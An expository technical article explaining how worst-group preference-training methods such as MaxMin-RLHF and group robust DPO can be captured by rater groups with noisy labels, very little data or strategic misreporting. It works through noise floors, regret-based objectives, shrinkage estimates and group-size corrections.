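# How noisy, tiny or adversarial rater groups can capture worst-group training objectives

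## How worst-group training works and what capture means

Worst-group training is a family of methods for fine-tuning one language model on the preferences of several groups of people. Ordinary preference training raises average satisfaction across everyone who supplied feedback, while worst-group training raises the satisfaction of whichever group is currently least satisfied. Social choice theory (the study of collective decisions) calls this the egalitarian or maximin rule. Researchers brought it to preference training for language models in 2024, mainly to protect minorities. However, a group can be the least satisfied for reasons that training cannot fix, and it can then pull the model towards its own preferences at everyone else's expense. How this happens depends on details of ordinary preference training, so this section explains that first.

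### Training on comparisons

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a model trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The result is called the reference policy, where a "policy" is a model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The developer then samples two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

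A popular way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

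The developer next fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score. Fitting means making the raters' actual picks as probable as possible under the model, which the developer does by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater picked and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. With a single reward model this is harmless, because the shift doesn't change the best policy either. It matters a good deal when someone compares one group's rewards with another's.

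In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what the raters saw, so a policy that produces very different text may get high scores that are meaningless. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

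Their own contribution was a shortcut. The problem above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. One can run that relation backwards and read a reward off any policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The leftover term cancels when one subtracts two rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves:

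$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each comparison pushes the policy towards the response the rater picked and away from the rejected one, most strongly when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected response higher.

### What an average does to a minority

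Both procedures pool all raters' labels. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed what happens when those raters fall into groups with different preferences. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the data and prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_u$, a single reward model converges on the weighted average $\sum_u \eta_u p_u$, which may not match anyone's preferences. They also derived a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

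Suppose 80% of raters always prefer a long answer to a short one and 20% always prefer the short one. The fitted reward gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.4, as if every rater moderately preferred long answers. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the long answer, relative to the reference policy, by $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of four, which matches the split among the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a million, so the policy almost never gives the short answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups conflict, the policy produces the majority's choice far more often than the population prefers it, and attributes this to the divergence penalty.

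Aggregate scores can hide large errors about individual groups. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the overall even split but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### Two ways to train for the worst-off group

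A rater group is a set of people whose labels the developer pools and treats as one voice. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group and replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At every step, MaxMin-RLHF estimates the current policy's expected reward under each group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest estimate, and updates the policy for that group alone. A group's weight is the share of a training update that comes from that group. Here the lowest group has a weight of one at that step and all the others have zero, so a group's weight over the whole run is the fraction of steps at which it had the lowest estimated reward.

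Developers often do not know which group each rater belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues added a clustering procedure. The developer first chooses the number of groups. The procedure then assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's picks most probable, refits each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each resulting group consists of raters who label alike, and it need not match any demographic category.

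The reward model's shift problem matters here because the minimum compares reward levels across groups, while raters' comparisons determine only the differences between rewards within a group. Developers commonly subtract the average so that each reward model has mean zero on its data. This makes the comparison across groups well defined, but it gives no reason to think that groups are equally content at a score of zero.

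Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built the same idea on DPO. (They shorten the name to GRPO, an abbreviation that also belongs to an unrelated method, Group Relative Policy Optimization.) With $D_g$ for the comparisons of group $g$, their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

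where the group weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the way to make a weighted average as large as possible is to put all the weight on its largest term. The right-hand form is useful because it lets the weights move gradually. The algorithm draws one comparison from the pooled data, computes its loss $\ell$, and raises the weight of the group it came from:

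$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ the number from group $g$, and $\eta$ a step size. The algorithm then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the policy on the same comparison, scaling the update by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. Comparisons from a small group are drawn rarely, but the factor $N/N_g$ makes each one count for more. These effects cancel on average, so having little data does not reduce a group's influence.

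Under this rule, a group's weight depends on its accumulated loss. If two groups start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights is the exponential of $\eta$ times the difference in their (size-adjusted) accumulated losses. If one group's loss stays above another's by even a small constant amount, the ratio of its weight to the other's therefore grows exponentially. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms in the DPO loss are zero and every group has the same loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Differences between the groups then come from how far and how fast their losses fall.

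Ramesh and colleagues also put a label for the rater's group into the prompt, which MaxMin-RLHF does not do, so the model can answer different groups differently. They prove that if the policy could take any form, the maximin version of the reward problem would have the same solution as the ordinary one, since each group would get its own best answers. Conflict arises because the groups share one set of model parameters and a finite amount of training. For policies in which only the last layer changes, they also show that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This guarantees that the algorithm reaches the worst-group objective, but does not establish that the objective picks out the right group.

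### Capture

Both methods are meant to focus training on badly served groups, so a heavy weight on one group is not in itself a sign of trouble. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on survey answers from five countries, weight moved to the two countries on which the starting model had done worst, and they took this as evidence that the method was working.

The difficulty is that loss mixes two things. Write $L_g^{*}$ for the lowest loss that any allowed model could reach on the data of group $g$. Then

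$$L_g(\pi) \;=\; L_g^{*} \;+\; \big(L_g(\pi) - L_g^{*}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the group's regret, the gap between what it gets and the best it could get. Training can reduce regret but not $L_g^{*}$, and the weight update depends on their sum. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, criticize Group Robust Preference Optimization for controlling the largest group loss but not each group's regret. A group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the best the model could do for it. The rule can therefore give one group extra weight that does not reduce its loss, while giving too little to another group that would have benefited.

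Capture occurs when one group holds most of the training weight for some reason other than being badly served in a way the model could fix without too much harm to other groups. How much harm is too much is a value judgement. A strict believer in maximin would accept any loss to the better-off groups so long as none of them became the new worst-off group, and so would count fewer cases as capture than someone who also cares about the average. Even the method's proponents do not seem to be that strict. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective "might be overly conservative" and offer a mixture with the average loss as an alternative.

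Noisy or inconsistent labels are one of four things that can cause capture. Raters may hurry or misread the instructions, or the developer may have grouped together people who disagree. Contradictory labels leave some loss that no model can remove, and the DPO loss doesn't distinguish a pair with a reversed label from a pair the model has failed to learn. Worst-group training responds to such pairs by raising the group's weight. *MixDPO* (2026), which works without group labels, instead gives ambiguous or weakly expressed preferences less influence.

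When a group has too few labels, its estimated reward or loss can also be far from the true value by chance, and the group that looks worst tends to be one whose estimate is too pessimistic. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing a population more finely increases this sampling uncertainty, so a developer who splits the raters further to protect small minorities makes the problem worse. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF came without statistical guarantees and provides a first one. Compared with ordinary training, the maximin objective needs extra samples on the order of $1/\Delta^4$, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies that figure by sixteen. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in entropy (a measure of spread) between the response distributions that the groups' rewards induce.

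A different problem arises when a group wants something that no allowed model can supply, even if its labels are plentiful and perfectly consistent. The group might want fluent answers in a language the model barely writes, or responses so far from the reference policy that the penalty rules them out. Its score stays low whatever the developer does, so it remains the worst group.

The remaining cause is misreporting. Groups with low scores get more weight, so raters who understand the rule have a reason to look worse served than they are. A comparison records only a choice, so they cannot state how strongly they feel, but they can pick options they don't prefer. The training data alone may not be enough to tell them apart from sincere raters with unusual tastes.

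All four causes can occur in one modest pool of raters. Suppose four groups judge the same assistant. Groups A, B and C supply 2,500 comparisons each, and group D supplies 25. Any of the three large groups could have noisy labels, a preference that can't be met or a habit of misreporting, none of which depends on the group's size. Group D is too small, whatever else is true of it. It might be a real minority that the developer recruited badly, or one careless person who spent half an hour rating. Neither objective includes a term for group size, so D counts in the minimum exactly as much as A does.

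## Theory: why a group with noisy labels draws the training weight

A group whose labels contradict one another has some loss no matter how good the model is. One can calculate the minimum from the loss function alone.

### The noise floor

Take a group whose members all prefer the same answer in every pair, and suppose that carelessness reverses a share $\epsilon$ of their labels at random (the flip rate). Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer the group really prefers. The average loss on the group's comparisons is then

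$$L(q) = -(1-\epsilon)\ln q \;-\; \epsilon \ln(1-q)$$

This curve is lowest at $q = 1-\epsilon$, where the model's uncertainty matches the label flip rate. At a 20% flip rate the minimum is $0.8 \times 0.22 + 0.2 \times 1.61$, or about 0.50 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural). This minimum is the group's noise floor. A consistent group's loss can approach zero as the model becomes more confident. Since every group starts at 0.69 under DPO, training can remove nearly all of the consistent group's loss but only a little over a quarter of the noisy group's. Even a 5% flip rate leaves a floor of 0.20.

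The loss floor applies to comparisons the model has not seen. A large model that trains on the same data several times can memorise individual reversed labels, which brings its training loss below the floor. The noisy group would then draw less weight, but only because the model had learned the group's labelling errors.

Reversed labels are hard to filter out by their high loss. According to *ROPO* (2024), which studies DPO on noisy data, loss separates reversed labels from correct ones only once the policy is close enough to its optimum. The policy must be even closer when the noise rate is higher or the raters' real preferences are nearer to 50-50. Late in training, many of the pairs that DPO weights most heavily are reversed, so noise may influence the policy by more than its share of the data.

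Sincere disagreement and near-indifference can also produce a floor. A group of sincere people who split 80-20 on every question has the same floor of 0.50 as the careless group, and so does a group of near-indifferent people who each pick the better answer 80% of the time. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, nobody can tell the three groups apart.

### From a lasting gap to nearly all the weight

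The update used by Ramesh and colleagues raises the logarithm of a group's weight, on average, by the step size times the group's loss. Suppose the noisy group sits at its floor of 0.50 while a consistent group's loss has fallen to 0.20. With an illustrative step size of 0.01, the ratio of their weights after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{noisy}}}{\alpha_{\text{consistent}}} = e^{\,0.01 \times 0.3 \times T}$$

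After 1,000 steps the ratio is $e^3$, about 20, which gives the noisy group 95% of the weight. After 2,000 steps it is about 400. With three consistent groups instead of one, the noisy group still has 87% after 1,000 steps and over 99% after 2,000.

This calculation keeps the gap fixed, but in a real run it may close. As weight shifts to the noisy group, the policy moves towards that group's preferences, and the other groups' losses may rise until they match its loss. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows when the gap remains in linear regression. If a model fitted to the noisy group alone gives every other group a loss no higher than the noisy group's irreducible error, that model also minimises the worst-group loss, and the other groups' data have no effect on it.

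The same reasoning gives a threshold for preferences, though this is a derivation and not a published result. Suppose that group A labels consistently and group B's labels are flipped 20% of the time. Their true preferences agree on most pairs but differ on a share $c$ of them, and one policy serves both groups without knowing which is asking. A policy that fits B alone gives 80% probability to B's preferred answer in every pair. A's loss under that policy is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ on the agreed pairs and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ on the contested ones. A's average loss is therefore no higher than 0.50, the lowest loss B can reach, if and only if $c$ is at most 20%.

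The threshold equals the flip rate because, under this policy, A's disagreements with B raise A's loss as much as an equal share of reversed labels would. So whenever the two groups disagree less often than B's labels flip, B gets all the weight and every contested pair is resolved in B's favor. If B's labels were clean, the same objective would split the contested pairs evenly.

Capture is therefore most complete when the groups mostly agree, which is probably the usual situation for a general assistant. If A and B instead disagree about every pair, the solution is an even split however noisy B is. B then holds 62.5% of the weight, but this only offsets the weaker effect of its noisy labels.

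A developer can reduce the harm by putting a group label in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do. The policy can then give group A its own answers even while group B draws the training weight, so A is harmed mainly by getting less training.

### Reward-based methods and the position of zero

MaxMin-RLHF compares expected rewards instead of losses, so the noise floor does not enter directly. Reversed labels affect it in another way. If a group really picks an answer with probability $p$, the reward model sees it picked with probability

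$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

which never exceeds $1-\epsilon$. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of $p'$, so at a 20% flip rate it cannot exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, about 1.39, however strongly the group feels. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, a gap of 2 to 0.99 and a gap of 4 to 1.32, so the strongest preferences lose the most.

| Flip rate | Noise floor (nats) | Largest fitted reward gap |
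|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no limit |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

The zero point of each group's reward scale determines whether shrunken gaps give the noisy group more or less weight. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the developer has to choose it. This argument is again derived from the Bradley-Terry formula, and it leaves out the divergence penalty for simplicity.

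Let A and B both have a true gap of 4 between the better and the worse answer in every pair. B's labels are flipped 20% of the time, so its fitted gap is 1.32, while A's is 4. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the trained policy gives each group its preferred answer 90% of the time, so the two groups are equally well served. If the objective measures each group's gain over the reference policy, A has gained $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ and B only 0.53, so the training weight goes to B. If it measures each group's shortfall from always receiving its preferred answer, A is short by $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ and B by only 0.13, so B appears better served and gets no weight until the two shortfalls are equal.

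Whether rewards count gains or shortfalls matters most for contested pairs. If they count gains, the maximin policy follows B's preference on every contested pair unless the groups disagree on more than roughly a third of all pairs. If they count shortfalls, the policy follows A's preference on contested pairs about 75% of the time. Neither case gives B the even split it would have got with clean labels.

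Common practice is closer to the gain convention. When developers centre each reward model on its own data and the reference policy wrote the responses in that data, the reference policy's expected reward is zero. On this reasoning, an ordinary implementation of MaxMin-RLHF would tend to favour noisy groups.

In the extreme case, a group's labels are all coin flips. Its fitted reward is flat, so its gain over the reference policy is zero under any policy. The minimum gain across groups therefore can't rise above zero. Once the divergence penalty is added back to the objective, the best policy is the reference policy itself, so this one group would keep preference training from changing the model at all.

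Mo and colleagues report a similar result for regression. They compare their method with an older rule that maximises the worst group's improvement over a baseline model whose coefficients are all zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated with the outcome in even one group, that group can't improve on the baseline, and the rule returns the baseline for everyone. The rule can also favour one group in less extreme cases. With two groups whose true slopes are 1 and −1, it returns 0, halfway between them. Adding 2 to both slopes makes them 3 and 1, and the rule then returns 1, the true slope of the group nearer the baseline. A rule based on regret returns 2, which is still halfway.

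The comparison with regression is limited because reversed preference labels shrink the fitted gaps, so the noise affects the comparison between groups under either rule. In regression, random error in the outcome does not change the true slopes, which is why Mo and colleagues can show that both rules are unaffected by it.

### The entropy lemma

*SharedRep-RLHF* has a result that would settle the matter if it held in general. For each group $u$ it considers the distribution over responses that the group's reward induces:

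$$\nu_u(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_u(x)}, \qquad Z_u(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

A group's induced distribution is the policy that ordinary preference training would produce for that group alone. By Lemma 3, the worst-off group at the maximin solution is the one whose induced distribution has the highest entropy. Reversed labels shrink reward gaps, which tends to flatten the distribution. A noisy group would therefore tend to be the worst-off group, wherever the developer set the zero point of the reward scale.

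But the lemma can't be true of arbitrary rewards. Adding 10 to every reward of one group doesn't change the induced distribution or its entropy, because the factor $e^{10/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z_u$ and cancels. It does raise the group's expected reward by 10, so that reward may no longer be the lowest. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity and addresses it with Assumption 1, which makes every reward a linear function, with bounded coefficients, of a known embedding (a list of numerical features of the prompt and response). According to the paper, this restricts the rewards enough to make comparisons across groups well defined. Linearity alone doesn't guarantee that, because a linear reward can still contain a constant if some feature has the same value for every response.

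To see what the lemma needs, rewrite the expected reward for a single prompt in terms of the induced distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u] \;=\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\nu_u(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] + \beta \ln Z_u$$

The induced distributions can determine how groups rank only if $Z_u$ is the same for every group. This is a substantial assumption, because $\beta \ln Z_u$ is the highest penalised reward any policy could earn from group $u$. Equal values give every group the same best score, which amounts to the shortfall convention with the penalty included. Under that convention, a noisy group tends to look well served.

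Even when all groups have the same $Z_u$, the group with the highest entropy need not be the worst off. The remaining term depends on how much probability $\nu_u$ gives to the responses that the shared policy produces, and that need not follow the entropy of $\nu_u$. Suppose there are two responses, an even reference policy and $\beta = 1$. Three groups have induced distributions of 90-10, 10-90 and 50-50, with rewards set so that $Z_u = 1$ for all of them. By symmetry, the maximin policy is an even split. Its expected reward is −0.51 for each of the two opinionated groups and 0 for the indifferent group, which has the highest entropy and is the best off.

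The lemma requires a common $Z_u$ and a shared policy under which the average of $-\ln \nu_u$ ranks the groups in the same order as their entropies. Assumption 1 guarantees neither. The paper's estimate that the maximin objective needs extra data on the order of $1/\Delta^4$ uses this lemma, so the estimate has the same restriction. The lemma is weak evidence that noisy groups capture reward-based training, and the argument from the gain convention is a better reason to expect it.

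### Subtracting the floor

The main reply to the noise problem is to rank groups by regret, which leaves out the best attainable loss $L_g^{*}$. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed this for supervised learning, where the standard worst-group method is group distributionally robust optimization. The criticism carries over to language models because, as *TPO* (2026) notes, MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Ramesh and colleagues follow the same worst-case paradigm. The regret objective is

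$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; \big(L_g(f) - L_g^{*}\big)$$

Their Proposition 1 is a small example in which the two rules give different answers. One group's data always equal 0.1. The other group's data are fair coin flips between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means, under squared-error loss.

| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Regret, constant group | Regret, noisy group | Worst regret |
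|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The noisy group's loss is at least 0.25 under any estimate, because that is the variance of a fair coin. It therefore has the highest loss under both estimates, and the worst-loss rule's choice depends only on that group. The rule chooses 0.6 instead of 0.3, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's loss by 0.21. The regret rule chooses 0.3.

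Agarwal and Zhang also prove more generally that if some model has small regret on every group, their method finds one that does too, up to an error that shrinks with more data. The corresponding guarantee for the worst-loss rule is looser when noise levels differ. For groups with the same mean but different variances, the regret rule's bound on each group's loss is that group's own variance plus the error term, while the worst-loss rule's bound uses the largest variance of any group instead.

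Their algorithm uses the same exponential weight update as Ramesh and colleagues, but with regret in the exponent. This reverses the outcome in the earlier example. The noisy group's loss is at its floor of 0.50, so the group has no regret and gains no weight, while the consistent group's loss is still 0.20 above its floor. After 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.01, the consistent group has about seven times the noisy group's weight.

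Regret is not always the better measure, and Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a counterexample. Three candidate models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 on one group, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on a second group. The third model seems the sensible choice, since it is far better than the second model for the second group and barely worse for the first. The worst-loss rule picks it. The regret rule picks the second model, whose largest regret is 0.5, because the third model's regret on the first group is slightly higher. This happens because the first group's regret is measured against a loss of zero, which only the first model achieves, and that model has a loss of 1 on the second group. A similar problem can arise with preferences when one group's ideal policy is very good for that group but useless as a compromise.

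Noise in the coin-flip example only adds a constant to the loss, which the subtraction removes, but reversed preference labels also pull the group's apparent ideal towards indifference. Suppose groups A and B disagree about 10% of pairs. Under the worst-loss rule, A has a regret of 0.36 and B has none, and the policy gives 80% to B's answer on contested pairs. Under the regret rule, both groups have a regret of about 0.11, a large improvement in the worst case, but the policy gives 68% to A's answer on contested pairs. Clean labels would have produced an even split, so the regret rule overshoots in A's favour.

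Whether the tilt towards A is a mistake depends on why B's labels are inconsistent. If B's members are nearly indifferent, they lose little when the model follows A's preferences, and the tilt seems reasonable. If they have strong preferences but rated carelessly, they lose as much as A would have lost had the model followed B's. Undoing the shrinkage requires an estimate of the flip rate, which the regret objective does not provide. Developers could get one by, for example, asking the same raters the same questions twice. I still expect regret to be the safer default for developers who suspect noise, since the worst-loss rule settles every dispute in B's favour just because B's labels are noisy.

 

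### Estimating the floor

Nobody knows a group's best attainable loss in advance, so the developer has to estimate it. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm refits a full model in every round, which is impractical for large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, developed cheaper procedures. The simplest has three stages:

1. Train a separate model on each group's data alone.
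2. Measure each separate model's loss on fresh data from its group, and take that as the estimate of the group's floor.
3. Train the shared model with the usual worst-group method, subtracting each group's estimated floor from its loss.

With $m$ groups and $T$ samples per group at each stage, this uses $3mT$ samples, and the error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Zhang and colleagues note that language-modelling researchers had already used similar methods, citing Oren and colleagues (2019) and Xie and colleagues (2023).

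Working in stages means the developer must fix the length of training beforehand and has no usable shared model until the last stage. The other algorithm therefore trains the separate models and the shared one at the same time. Early on, the separate models are still poor, so the estimated floors are too high and the regrets too low. This bias provably shrinks fast enough to keep the overall rate of convergence nearly optimal. The proofs assume convex losses, but the loss is not convex when a whole language model is fine-tuned. Both algorithms also require training one extra model for every group, which takes considerable compute if there are dozens of groups.

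When groups supply different amounts of data, Zhang and colleagues obtain a separate guarantee for each. The error bound for a group with $n_i$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, so the smallest groups have the weakest guarantees. A group with 25 comparisons would have an error bound about ten times as large as that of a group with 2,500.

The estimated floor can be too low or too high. If the developer measures it on the same 25 comparisons that the separate model trained on, the model may have memorised them, including the noise. The estimate is then close to zero, and subtracting it removes almost none of the noise. If the developer measures the floor on fresh comparisons, a model trained on so little data will probably do badly. The estimate is then too high, and a group that the shared model serves poorly can appear to have no regret.

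Agarwal and Zhang offer a partial remedy: divide each group's regret by a scale that is larger for groups with less data. In a pool with three groups of 2,500 comparisons and one of 25, the small group's scale would be about twelve times as large as the others'. This makes it much harder for the small group to capture training through a bad estimate. It also weakens the guarantee for that group, which may be left with a correspondingly larger regret even if that regret is real and not an estimation error.

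## Theory: why a tiny group can set the minimum, and what size rules and uncertainty estimates do

A small sample makes a group's current satisfaction as hard to estimate as its floor. A tiny group can therefore receive training weight even when the model serves it as well as any other group.

### Selection by chance

In the earlier pool, groups A, B and C supplied 2,500 comparisons each and group D supplied 25. The developer measures satisfaction by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a group's raters prefer the trained model's response to the reference policy's. Suppose the true win rate is 60% in every group. The measured rate will differ from the true rate by chance, typically by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ (the standard error) for $n$ independent comparisons. This is 0.01 for each large group and 0.1 for D.

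Here D comes out lowest about 47% of the time, compared with 25% if all four groups were the same size. This happens because the three large groups' estimates are nearly always within two or three points of the truth, while D's is typically ten points off and is too low half the time. For the same reason, D also comes out highest about 47% of the time.

More tiny groups make this worse. With three groups of D's size beside the three large ones, one of the tiny groups comes out lowest about 85% of the time, and with five, this rises to over 95%.

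Chance can also hide a real difference. Suppose A's true win rate is five points below that of every other group. If all four groups had 2,500 comparisons, A would have the lowest measured win rate more than 99.9% of the time. If D had only 25 comparisons and the others still had 2,500, D would be lowest instead about 31% of the time.

These errors may not average out over a training run. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model once, before it trains the policy, so any error in D's reward model stays for the whole run. The same would happen if the developer kept estimating D's win rate from the same 25 comparisons. If D's estimate stays ten points too low as the model changes, training keeps returning to D until D is actually ten points better off than the others. If the estimate stays ten points too high, D can fall ten points behind before training gives it any weight. So a small group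 may capture the training or be neglected by it, and the developer can't tell which from the 25 comparisons alone.

### Pessimism, optimism and shrinkage

Accounting for uncertainty can make D more or less likely to set the minimum, depending on whether the estimate is pessimistic or optimistic. A pessimistic estimate subtracts a margin that grows with the uncertainty. With the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors, D's estimate falls by about 20 points and each large group's by 2, so D comes out lowest about 95% of the time. An optimistic estimate adds the margin, and D comes out lowest about 3% of the time.

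There is a reasonable argument for the pessimistic version. A developer who wants to be sure that no group is badly served can't be sure about D, because its true win rate could be far below the one measured from 25 comparisons. But training the model on D's preferences doesn't produce more comparisons, so D's margin stays just as wide. D's measured win rate would have to rise almost 18 points above the other groups' before the weight moved elsewhere.

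The optimistic version requires strong evidence of need before a group gets any weight. This nearly rules out capture by chance, but it also overlooks small groups that really are badly served. Agarwal and Zhang's rescaling of regret has a similar tendency, because a given regret counts for less in a group with little data.

Shrinkage is a middle course. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and it pulls uncertain estimates further:

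$$\hat v_g^{\,\text{shrunk}} = \bar v + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}\,\big(\hat v_g - \bar v\big)$$

Here $\hat v_g$ is the group's measured win rate, $s_g$ its standard error, $\bar v$ the average, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the groups' true win rates. If the true rates and the errors are both roughly normal, and $\bar v$ and $\tau$ are known, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

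Suppose the developer expects true win rates to vary with a standard deviation of five points. Shrinkage then keeps 20% of the distance between D's measured win rate and the average, and 96% of that distance for a large group. If D's measured win rate is 45% and the average is 60%, D's shrunken estimate is 57%. If A, a large group, has a measured win rate of 55%, its estimate stays at about 55%. A therefore counts as the worst-off group, although D's measured win rate is ten points lower.

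The table gives the chance that D comes out lowest under each approach. All groups have a true win rate of 60% in the first column, and D's is 45% in the second.

| Estimate | D as well served as the rest | D truly 15 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (minus 1.96 standard errors) | 95% | over 99% |
| Raw | 47% | 92% |
| Shrunken (expected spread of 5 points) | 35% | 85% |
| Optimistic (plus 1.96 standard errors) | 3% | 36% |

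Compared with the raw estimate, shrinkage lowers the chance of wrongly selecting D by 12 percentage points and the chance of rightly selecting it by 7. This modest improvement depends on the expected spread, and four groups give a developer very little information about the true spread. With an expected spread of two points instead of five, a D served as well as the other groups would come out lowest only 17% of the time, less than an even share of 25%.

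Using shrinkage also means assuming that a group with little data is probably about as satisfied as everyone else. Developers adopt worst-group training partly because they doubt that. But the assumption has less effect as more data arrive. With 384 comparisons, D's estimate would keep about 79% of its distance from the average.

### The group-size adjustment

The best-known size correction in worst-group training favours small groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, added a term to each group's loss that depends only on the group's size $n_g$:

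$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_g\;\left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The developer chooses the constant $C$. The adjustment acts like a pessimistic estimate because adding to a loss has the same effect on the ranking as subtracting from a reward, and because the standard error, like the adjustment, shrinks as $\sqrt{n_g}$ grows. In win-rate units, a margin of 1.96 standard errors is the same as $C = 0.98$.

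Its purpose is different, though, because Sagawa and colleagues were correcting for overfitting, which makes a small group look better served than it is. They trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 photographs, only 56 of which showed waterbirds against a land background. Even with strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages memorising), accuracy on that smallest group fell 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

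The adjustment raised test accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On photographs of celebrities, where the smallest group had 1,387 images and the groups overfitted by more similar amounts, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. $C=2$ worked best for the bird photographs. At $C=4$ the correction was too strong, improving accuracy on small groups but reducing it on large ones.

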